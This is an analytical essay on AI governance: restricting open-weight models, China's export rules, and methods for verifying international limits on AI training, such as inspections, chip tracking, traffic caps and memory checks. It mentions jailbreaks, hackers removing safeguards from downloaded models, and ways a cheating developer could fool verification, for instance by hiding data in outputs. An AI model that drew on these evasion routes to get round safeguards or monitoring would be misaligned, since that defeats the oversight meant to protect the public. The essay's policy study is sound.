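Governments have more control over future versions of a model than over copies already released. Moonshot can't improve the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, and those copies will fall behind the frontier. Its next model will need chips, money and perhaps the outputs of other companies' models to train on, and a government can restrict all of these. In October Anthropic made this kind of training, called distillation, harder by stopping users from editing the history of a conversation, which can help them extract the model's reasoning. None of these measures affects a copy on somebody's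 own machine, and the person running it can also remove its safeguards. R Street reports that within weeks of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language platforms were discussing how to remove its safeguards.

Tech Policy Press argues that a ban is worth having even if some people evade it. Gun and copyright laws don't stop everyone either, and driving a dangerous model underground would make it less attractive to use. This is a good argument where the harm grows with the number of users, as with fraud or fake pornography. A ban that stops 95% of people from using a model for fraud prevents most of the fraud. But the argument is poor where one user can do enormous damage, because the remaining 5% will probably include the most determined people.

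An engineer at Zhipu made the opposite case to Cheung and Wang, arguing that most people lack the computing power to run such a large model at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and that the United States could do it but already has better models. A lack of computing power may prevent a large campaign, but an attacker who needs only one working exploit can rent a server for a few days. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 produced for about $1,000 each suggest that cost is a weak barrier.

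### Restrictions before publication

Little control remains after a model is published, so the decision to publish matters most. A developer can delay publication, limit who can use the model first, or leave dangerous material out of it.

Delaying a model's general release gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic did this in April by restricting the release of Mythos, and OpenAI did something similar in June, when it initially offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved. According to Steptoe, the list is secret and nobody can apply to join it. OpenAI said that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". A delay stops being useful once another developer publishes a similar model, which currently takes a matter of months.

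A staged release suits hosted models better than open ones. If a customer of a hosted model turns out to be untrustworthy, the developer can close the account. But if a developer sends weights to 20 organisations, any of them could leak the file, which would end the staged release. Özcan and colleagues therefore propose deciding in advance how open each model should be, and allowing more openness only for models that developers have shown to be safe.

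The United States has no settled process for deciding whether to withdraw or restrict a released model. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard way to judge a model's security risks and no proportionate remedies when it finds one. The end of the Fable dispute shows that milder remedies exist, at least for hosted models. The government first readmitted trusted partners and then accepted a better filter, and it could have started with those measures.

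Filtering the training data is the most promising option for open-weight models. Developers usually make a model safe by training it to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge stays in the weights, and Özcan and colleagues warn that users can get at it through fine-tuning or a jailbreak. If a developer removes the dangerous texts before training, the model never learns the material, so a jailbreak can't retrieve it. Moonshot said it left dangerous material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

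There is some evidence that the effects of filtering training data survive tampering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models on data from which they had removed texts relevant to biological weapons. The models kept their other abilities and withstood much larger amounts of hostile fine-tuning than models with conventional safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question, for instance through a search tool. The models were small by today's standards, with about 7 billion weights, and a much larger model may be better at working out what the filter removed.

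Filtering training data is much less useful against hacking. A model needs particular facts to help with a pathogen, and a developer can try to remove the texts that contain them, but to find flaws in software it mainly needs to understand software. By Anthropic's account, the disputed Fable jailbreak was a request to find and fix the flaws in a program. Programmers do this routinely, so few of them would want a model that lacked the skill.

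### China's rules on publication

Because the strongest open-weight models come from China, the Chinese government has more influence than the US government over which models become public. It has good reasons to let companies keep publishing them. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. Open models let developers around the world contribute improvements, and they give Chinese chipmakers models to optimise their products for. Openness also helps Chinese companies win foreign customers who wouldn't trust a service hosted in China.

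Chinese scholars add a security argument that a ministry or army holding a model's weights can run it offline, on secret data, and no foreign company can cut off its access. The later suspension of Fable 5 illustrated their point well.

But Chinese officials and scholars also worry about losing control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping called in a July speech both for openness and for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster concludes that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. By then, the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

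The leading idea is tiered release. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to file paperwork for basic models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not be allowed to publish technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid publication of any model whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. If applied strictly, the rule on computer flaws would probably block publication of every recent flagship model from Z.ai and Moonshot.

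On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) proposed in *Announcement No. 48* to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports, and invited comments until 15 November. Until the new list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of these technologies and state the recipient, destination country and intended use. Anything already public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt.

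The rules are milder in detail than the headline suggests. Xie and Huang (2026) describe them in *Ministry of Commerce Explains Revision of Export Technology Catalogue*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Exporting AI technology for generating malicious code would be banned, while exporting AI technology for finding software flaws would need a licence. A company that wanted to open-source a restricted technology would automatically get a licence almost as soon as it filed. Foreigners could still use restricted models over a network without a licence, but installing one on a foreign customer's own computers would count as an export.

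This is almost the reverse of the American order, which restricted access to a model whose weights never left the country. Beijing would leave access alone and control the transfer of the model itself, which makes more sense if the aim is to keep the ability to withdraw it. The automatic licence for open-sourcing creates an enormous gap in that control, presumably on purpose, but officials can later stop granting it. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) likewise interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing can shut off the flow of models but isn't doing so now.

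Chinese companies have continued to publish model weights. According to Raschka's figures, Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, almost three weeks after the registration rule came into force. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicts that China's most powerful models won't remain freely downloadable. That prediction could still prove right, because Chinese companies would have less reason to publish if they caught up in computing power or if somebody used a Chinese model in a serious attack on China.

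The ministry also plans to keep the list up to date by dropping technologies once they are no longer advanced, according to CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Export Technology Catalogue* (2026). That would protect China's lead, but it would do little about dangers that remain after a technology is surpassed. For example, a model that can write malicious code can still do harm after a newer model does it better.

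### Does restriction drive use out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open-weight models can make things worse by driving their use into settings that nobody supervises. A company that runs a Chinese model through an American host leaves records, and the host may filter dangerous requests. If the United States bans the host from offering the model, the company can download the same model from a foreign site and run it privately, without the host's records or filtering.

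The same could happen when a government restricts a hosted model. R Street expects developers in Jakarta, São Paulo or Nairobi to avoid a technology that Washington can turn off, and to use Chinese models instead. It also mentions Fugu, a system that the Japanese company Sakana AI designed to combine several models and get around access restrictions. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen, two days after the suspension of Fable 5.

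These examples show that alternatives exist, but not how many people switched to them. Work on Rio's model must have begun well before June. Eighteen days is also little time to move a business to another model, and most customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models. A longer or repeated suspension would be a better test.

The argument is strongest when one country acts alone. Brookings warns that an American ban on Chinese models would reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and users elsewhere could ignore the ban. The argument is weaker against a limit on new releases shared by the governments of the main publishers. Users can move to an unsupervised model only if someone has published one that is good enough, and very few companies publish weights near the frontier. If Beijing stopped Z.ai and Moonshot from releasing new open-weight models, the best new ones would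 come from American companies such as Amazon, which are further behind and which Washington can regulate.

Even then, people would keep improving published models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro with fine-tuning and better tools, and some would do it on machines no government knows about.

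## How could countries check each other's AI development?

Nobody can inspect every machine that runs a downloaded model, so most verification proposals focus on the large data centres where companies train new models. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop international tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Fortune (2026) explains that a company can't credibly slow down alone, because it might lose ground to less cautious rivals. The company therefore wants proof that its rivals are slowing down too, and a country would want the same.

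Checking another country's AI development is harder than regulating companies at home. A domestic inspector deals with a company that may be lying to its government, but a foreign inspector may face a company and a government that are lying together. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) criticizes AI researchers for often confusing the two tasks.

### From declarations to hidden sites

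Verification would start with each country declaring its AI chips and the data centres that hold them. This list would show how much compute the country has and where, which is sensitive if some of the chips belong to its army. Governments could exchange such lists immediately, but they would then have to check whether the lists are true.

Inspectors can visit data centres, count the chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras to make sure no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think these inspections could begin almost at once. Countries would have to let foreigners into the buildings, but the inspectors wouldn't need to see any software.

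A less intrusive option would be for a chip to report its location by exchanging signals with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds shows that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. However, the chip proves its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can have another device answer in its place. Manufacturers didn't design today's chips to stop a well-equipped state from doing this, so the method isn't ready.

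Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which a data centre logs every job, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of that time, 360,000 chip-hours a month remain unexplained. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, so the unexplained hours would add up to enough for a run of that size in about eight months.

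Inspectors can check an entry in the log by rerunning part of the job on other chips and comparing the results. They need the developer's code, data and weights to do this, and these are its most valuable secrets. Both sides would therefore want to run the checks in a data centre that they trust not to leak anything, which they would first have to build. Until then, inspectors could do the same checks only if the developer let them see everything.

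If an agreement limits models' capabilities, inspectors also have to test the models. A developer could cheat by submitting a weaker model than the one it uses. Some chips already offer a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that can run only code both sides have approved. Inspectors could use it to confirm that the tested and deployed models are the same, without seeing the weights. Scher and Thiergart expect basic versions of this soon, but doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a powerful state.

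Better hardware won't help if the tests are poor. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, an informal digest of Scher and Thiergart's report, warns that as of 2026, AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

Finally, inspectors have to search for chips that nobody declared. Analysts can recognise large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment, while sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spies may lead to others. Intelligence agencies can already do much of this without the other country's permission. These methods reveal a site's location and rough size, but seldom what its chips are computing.

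### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues arrange the methods into six layers. Each could in principle be enough on its own to verify an agreement, even if a state is determined to cheat. Their analysis draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts.

| Layer | Evidence | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip has done | Clearest view of the chips' work | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
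| Network taps | Data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared job | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, to check that declared jobs add up | Fit existing chips | The analysis probably needs separate, trusted computers |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Simple and ready to use | Few people may know of a violation, and they may be loyal |
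| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from agents, hacking and intercepted messages | May need no cooperation | Other countries can't easily check it |

Several layers of verification are harder to defeat than one. If three layers each have a 30% chance of missing a violation, and their failures are unrelated, all three will miss it only about 3% of the time. But some failures are probably related. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on an insider revealing the violation, so a small and loyal team could defeat both.

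Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. They expect states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. For example, nobody has worked out how to confirm from the traffic between chips that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared.

The most ambitious devices are flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs). A FlexHEG is a secure processor beside an AI chip, in an enclosure that can destroy the chip if it detects tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how these processors could measure a training run. Each intermediate result would carry a receipt for the computing that produced it, and the next processor to use that result would add a receipt for its own work. Inspectors could trace the receipts back to the random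 numbers that training started from, and add them up to get the total floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the finished model.

The receipts could also contain hashes of the training data, so that the developer could later prove to auditors which data it had used. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal the file's contents. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

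Countries may struggle to agree on a processor that all of them trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording hashes of everything that enters or leaves a cluster, which would not require such a processor. The hashes are only raw evidence, so inspectors would still have to replay the work elsewhere and decide whether it broke the rules.

If a verification device can also stop chips, whoever controls it could misuse that power over another country's computers. Baker and colleagues would therefore require several parties to approve any shutdown.

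### How much secrecy would states give up?

Two large reports on verification reach different conclusions about what is possible now. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, deliberately assumes conditions that make verification hard. It assumes that developers can split training among small, distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that algorithms may improve rapidly. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work.

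Even so, they find that countries could already verify compliance with an agreement to pool resources for a common project. Countries could also share chips or knowledge about AI risks, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse. But countries couldn't yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute.

Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious work would change this. Countries would need to install monitoring hardware in data centres and build a data centre whose hardware and code both sides had checked. It would analyse secret material without revealing it to either side. But they expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years of effort, partly because states are unlikely to let rivals examine their weapons in detail.

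Scher and Thiergart also assume that powerful states will try to cheat, but in their scenario leaders are strongly committed to preventing a catastrophe. They study three tasks: locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that model tests are genuine. The vast majority of methods they review need years of research before anyone could use them. Yet they conclude that countries could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, because inspectors with enough access often don't need the missing technology.

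The two reports therefore agree fairly closely about the technology but differ on how much states would let a rival see. Harack and colleagues want methods that let a state keep its secrets, and they find none ready for computing in data centres. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments frightened enough to let inspectors in. If a crisis came in the next year or two, governments would probably have to choose between very intrusive inspections and an agreement they couldn't verify, unless they switched off the data centres.

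Scher and Thiergart add that the United States might not need an international agreement, at least for a while, if export controls and good security preserved its lead. That looked more plausible in 2024 than it does today, with Moonshot only two to three months behind.

### Can inspectors tell whether chips are training a new model?

A ban on new training would be much easier to accept if existing models could keep running, because many businesses use them. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a data centre is only running models, not training them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines ways to do this quickly with simple additions to existing machines.

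The simplest methods rely on training usually needing far more communication than inference, which is the running of a trained model. During training, chips constantly exchange gradients, which are the corrections to the model's weights. During inference, mostly text passes in and out. The essay estimates that the fast connections between racks of chips carry about 400 gigabytes a second, so a 10-gigabyte gradient crosses in a fortieth of a second. If inspectors limited the connection to 100 kilobytes a second, the same transfer would take about 28 hours. Training a frontier model takes thousands of such exchanges, and at that speed even one thousand would take more than three years.

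Ordinary text services could operate within that limit. In late 2025, Google was processing about 480 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, a month, with computing power equal to roughly three million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each rack held 100 of these chips, it would handle about 6,000 tokens, or around 20 kilobytes, a second. Services that produce video would need a higher limit.

Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar arrangement, in which groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but have only a slow connection to the outside. Inspectors would need access to the building and the cables but not to any code, so the developer would reveal very little.

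Developers can train in ways that need less communication. Much current training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts is inference, so a check that looks only for heavy traffic could miss a large part of the training. The essay concludes that existing prototypes would probably be ineffective.

Inspectors can learn more by recomputing a sample of outputs. The developer declares which model it is running, and a device on the cable records the traffic. Inspectors then give some of the recorded inputs to the declared model and check whether it produces the same outputs. The match isn't perfect, because small irregularities in the hardware can change the result. With current prototypes, a cheating developer could hide other data in about 1% of the output without arousing suspicion. A proposed target is less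 than 0.01%.

Another method checks that the chips aren't storing a secret model. Inspectors have the chips fill nearly all of their memory with data calculated from a number the inspectors choose, and then ask for random pieces of it. A chip that has kept the space for something else has to recalculate the data, so it responds later than a chip that has stored it.

This check has to cover nearly all the memory, because a hidden one-gigabyte model would take up only about 0.005% of the 19,200 gigabytes in a rack with 100 of Nvidia's B100 chips. After each wipe, the developer reloads its approved model over a fast connection. A secret model would have to be reloaded over the slow connection, and at 100 kilobytes a second, three gigabytes would take over eight hours. The secret model could therefore never finish loading if inspectors wiped the memory every few minutes.

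Inspectors can also use proof of work or proof of memory, which means measuring how much computing or memory the declared requests need and comparing it with what the servers can supply. Under the essay's standard, it would be enough for declared inference to account for more than 95% of the total. The example of DeepSeek-V3 suggests that a cheat could do more with the remaining 5% in a larger data centre. That 5% will also allow more as training requires less computing.

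According to the essay, any one of these three checks would probably delay training by at least a year with current algorithms, if it were accurate enough. The author was confident that governments could remove fast cables or install speed limits with a year's notice. The author also thought that recomputation and proof of work or memory were probably practical, but doubted that frequent memory wipes were. No prototype the author knew of was accurate enough. In a later note, the author was more optimistic and expected working prototypes of some of these checks within months. All of these estimates could be wrong if AI systems quickly invented training methods that need even less communication.

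Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two prototypes. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that recomputes outputs from a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. Both companies could profit from demand for verification, so it helps that outsiders control the tests at Lucid. Still, success on a few racks wouldn't show that a system works in a data centre with tens of thousands of chips.

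Chips that can't train models would make most of these checks unnecessary. Companies such as Groq make chips specialised for running trained models, but MIRI warns that a determined state might manage to train models on them anyway. Manufacturers would have to design new chips that prevent training.

### Would human inspectors be enough?

Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety, argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that governments don't need to wait for any of this technology. They propose Whole-Lab Inspection, in which the United States and China would place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. They would also work alongside employees, question them and examine the hardware.

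AI companies already collect most of the information inspectors would need. They log experiments to track compute and research, and Choussat and Khoja say that most companies also record employees' screens and keystrokes. An inspector could list the jobs that use the most compute and ask what each one is for.

Inspectors who read the code and talk to the researchers could enforce much more specific rules than a limit on FLOP, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, or restrictions on the skills that developers add after the main stage of training. They would have a good chance of distinguishing an experiment that makes a model harder to jailbreak from one that makes it better at hacking, which a power meter can't do.

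However, the logs belong to the company under inspection. Inspectors would probably notice a violation that many employees knew about, but they might miss a project that the government ran on separate computers with a few trusted people. Choussat and Khoja would guard against this by comparing chipmakers' sales records with the computers each country declares, and by checking satellite images and electricity use. So their proposal also depends on finding hidden chips.

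They also suggest that inspectors could use a company's own AI agents to search its records. That seems a poor idea if the company may be lying. Their alternative, an outside AI system that the inspectors trust, makes more sense.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* supports part of their case, since it rates on-site inspection as usable now, but it warns that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The strictest proposed form of AI auditing would include surprise visits, destructive tests on sample hardware and constant monitoring for deception, but the researchers who proposed it say it isn't yet feasible.

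Other people who favour a pause think it would be much more drastic without better verification tools. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. The new tools would let the data centres switch back on. If this is right, an agreement is possible without secure hardware but would be far less disruptive with it.

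The AI researcher David Krueger has even less confidence in technical verification. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it is more complicated and less robust than simply halting production of the chips (openparliament.ca). Inspectors can confirm that a factory has closed more easily than they can interpret a data centre's traffic, but closing factories would do nothing about chips already in use.

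Choussat and Khoja are probably right that inspections could start without a new invention, but it is much less certain that inspectors would catch a state trying hard to deceive them. Choussat and Khoja rely on comparisons with arms control and on the records companies already keep, and they cite no trial of the full scheme.

### Secrets, spies and costs

Whole-Lab Inspection would show a rival almost everything an AI company knows. An inspector who reads the company's code may well learn how to train its models, whereas counting warheads doesn't reveal how to build them. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets already leak, because employees change jobs and publish research, and a foreign government can bribe staff or break into networks.

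This reply is only partly convincing. Moonshot would have had little reason to distill Claude, as it is alleged to have done, if it could easily have stolen the underlying methods. Official access would probably spread secrets faster than today's leaks do. The leading country would lose more, so it would have good reason to refuse. And if the agreement later collapsed, its rival would be better prepared to race.

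Technical methods can protect secrets by limiting what inspectors check. Amodo wants the parties to agree on a short list of claims, for instance that a model used for internal research has passed certain tests. Inspectors would check those claims without seeing the weights, training data or customers' messages. But the less inspectors see, the more they have to trust the device that reports the results.

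In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a similar objection to Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together. Its supporters call it "trustless" because neither side could cheat. Friedman points out that the two countries would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

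Joint research can reduce mistrust of the devices. If engineers from both countries can take apart and test the same sensor, neither side has to take the other's word that it works. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could do such research in a way that both trust, and notes that some of the available methods are more mature than others. Spying is harder to prevent, because a visitor can always look around. Harack and colleagues advise countries to build AI facilities away from sensitive sites where possible, but this won't help with data centres already built near them.

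Verification would also be expensive. According to Friedman, Plan A calls for declarations and retrofits covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, and many essential systems don't exist yet by the project's own assessment. Whole-Lab Inspection needs fewer devices but many skilled inspectors. Supporters of an agreement can reply that closing data centres would cost more. Taps and sensors may be good value if they let a country keep using most of its chips.

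Some critics expect Plan A to lead to a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that people in the technology industry tend to treat fairly ordinary regulation as if only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The design by Baker and colleagues addresses this concern more specifically, because it covers only large-scale computing and would leave home computers alone. This reassurance will hold only as long as dangerous training requires thousands of chips.

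Even a perfect verification system wouldn't make governments want an agreement. Panda writes that politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has, and expects the same with AI. Panda also warns that a government that demands protection against every conceivable trick will find every agreement inadequate, including some that would make it safer.

Cankaya concedes in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that governments currently prefer to accelerate AI development and that the possibility of verification alone probably won't change their minds. But if something else does, there may be little time to act. Researchers would need to have done most of the work on verification already, which is a good argument for funding it now.

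### Countable chips and visible sites

All these methods depend on knowing which chips exist. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains why this is realistic for new chips. Besides ASML's machines and TSMC's factories, the most advanced AI chips require TSMC's packaging plants, which join the processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory. With so few factories, inspectors could follow each new chip until it reaches a registered data centre.

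Chips already in use are harder to count. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. If training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, a million would be enough for many secret projects.

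Knowing who owns the chips doesn't always reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the chips, although it doesn't try to include smaller sites.

Finding undeclared chips also depends on sites being large enough to see. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100 chips, if nobody has tried to hide them. That figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous training needs fewer chips.

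## How long can limits on computing power hold as training gets cheaper?

A fixed limit on training compute probably works for only a few years, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Two proposed agreements are designed to deal with this. One, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would freeze the size of training runs and restrict research. The other, Plan A, would let AI advance on a schedule and is meant to finish before the limits fail. Estimates of how long such limits could last range from 19 months to a few decades, largely because they differ on how much computing power a cheating country could use.

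### Why a fixed limit weakens

Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is well below the maximum of an Nvidia H100, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. One chip would need 10^24 / (4 × 10^14) seconds, or about 29,000 days, to reach the limit. A thousand chips would reach it in 29 days, and 16 chips in roughly five years. A group with 16 chips would be of little concern, since its model would be badly out of date before it was finished.

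Now suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed by a factor of 27. Training a model with the same ability then takes 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips can do in about 67 days. The group can do this without buying more hardware, and its training run is far below the limit.

Cheaper chips let more people afford a given number of training operations, but only better algorithms reduce the number needed to reach a given capability. The table therefore uses the estimate that algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year and leaves out improvements in hardware.

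| Efficiency gain | FLOP for the same ability | Time on 16 chips | Years until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^24 | 5 years | 0 |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 6 months | 2.2 |
| 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^22 | 67 days | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 10^22 | 18 days | 4.5 |

The models that people can train legally also get better. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took about 64 times the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls 2.8-fold a year, a developer could match GPT-5 within the limit after about four years.

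These figures leave out failed experiments and the skill needed to run the training, both of which help limits on computing power last longer. But the figures also leave out an easier route, since a group can download a strong model and fine-tune it with a small fraction of the original compute.

### MIRI's proposed halt

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a halt led by the United States and China. Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They don't think developers will learn to control it before they build it, and they fear that building it without that control would lead to human extinction.

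Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. People could keep using today's models. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, so the agreement would ban repeating either run, even though both models' weights can already be downloaded. Scher and colleagues chose low thresholds because nobody knows how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

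The coalition would search for existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s provide would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to an estimate in Astral Codex Ten, the price of computing falls 30% a year. At that rate, the same computing power would cost less than $90,000 after five years.

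The 16-chip rule and the FLOP rule leave a gap. A cluster of 16 chips reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 18 days. Running it longer requires approval, but no inspector monitors a cluster that small, so the coalition would have to rely on the owner's honesty or on somebody reporting the run. After a 100-fold gain in efficiency, a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today could be trained without approval.

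Scher and colleagues acknowledge that models trained at the limit will become more capable, "potentially much more", between now and the start of an agreement. Governments could lower the thresholds later. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Officials would enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers.

Research is much harder to police than large training runs, because a researcher can test some ideas on very little hardware. But if Josephson and colleagues are right that the largest savings appear only with a great deal of compute, a ban on large runs would also make some research harder.

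The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The thresholds lose most of their force in four or five years, so the halt would have to depend heavily on the research ban. The researchers believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely chips are to spread and new suppliers are to ease today's bottlenecks.

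### Plan A's race against its own limits

Plan A assumes that any such agreement will eventually fail, so the parties should get what they need from it before then. The plan comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but think they can slow it down until the world is ready.

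In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. Without that agreement, superintelligence arrives in 2030 in the scenario. During the early 2030s, they raise the limit on AI capability at the same rate in both countries. In 2035 they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AI systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe. They restart development in 2040.

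*Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, describes a plan in which the two countries would send every new chip to a data centre that both can audit. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to such sites. The project expects to find 98.5% of the existing chips.

Two estimates in the same essay explain the choice of 2040. The project calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid the remaining 1.5% and used it to train military AI. The essay also estimates that in "a few decades" people will be able to train a dangerous AI on the sort of hardware a university owns. That would make an agreement between countries that don't trust each other impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered supercomputers.

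Plan A's estimate of a few decades is much longer than the table above suggests, even allowing for the far larger models it is concerned with. Suppose, as an illustration, that the first dangerous AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train, ten thousand times MIRI's limit. For 16 of today's chips to train it in a year, algorithms would have to become about 50,000 times more efficient. If efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year, that would take ten and a half years. For it to take 25 years, growth would have to slow to about 1.5-fold a year. An estimate of a few decades seems to require that the first dangerous AI take much more computing power than this, or that algorithmic progress slow sharply.

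Plan A tries to slow the algorithmic progress that makes training cheaper. Companies would have to publish their training methods, so a company that found a better algorithm couldn't keep the profit from it. Regulators would also steer companies towards improving their models with more chips, which inspectors can count, rather than better algorithms, which anyone can copy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would also stop companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but wouldn't search anyone's computer for old ones.

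Publishing AI companies' algorithms would also help secret projects that break the limits. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, estimates that these projects could use 38% of all progress if companies published their algorithms. The share would be 24% if only selected auditors and researchers could see the algorithms and they passed on what matters for safety. It would be 7% if the auditors and researchers worked in near-total isolation, but then governments and the public would learn almost nothing about whether the models were safe. The co-author prefers openness, arguing that regulators can't write good rules for technology they can't examine.

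The same co-author cites a median estimate that a well-run Chinese project could divert 0.5% of the world's AI compute. A passage from the Plan A analysis, quoted by a reader under *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80% confidence range of 0.1% to 1.4%. The co-author puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to, at about 20%, and the chance that the agreement breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. These are all judgments by people who designed the plan, and they say that members of their own team had different intuitions about secret projects.

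The percentage of chips hidden from inspectors can also be misleading, because the same percentage means more chips as the total grows. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so if 1.5% were hidden, that would be 300,000 chips. If the total grew tenfold, inspectors would have to find 99.85% of the chips to keep the hidden number at 300,000. Plan A makes this harder because it has both countries build far more computing power during the agreement.

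### How many chips are already missing?

Smuggling under US export controls gives some idea of how many chips people can hide when they have a strong reason to. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's total and a third of China's.

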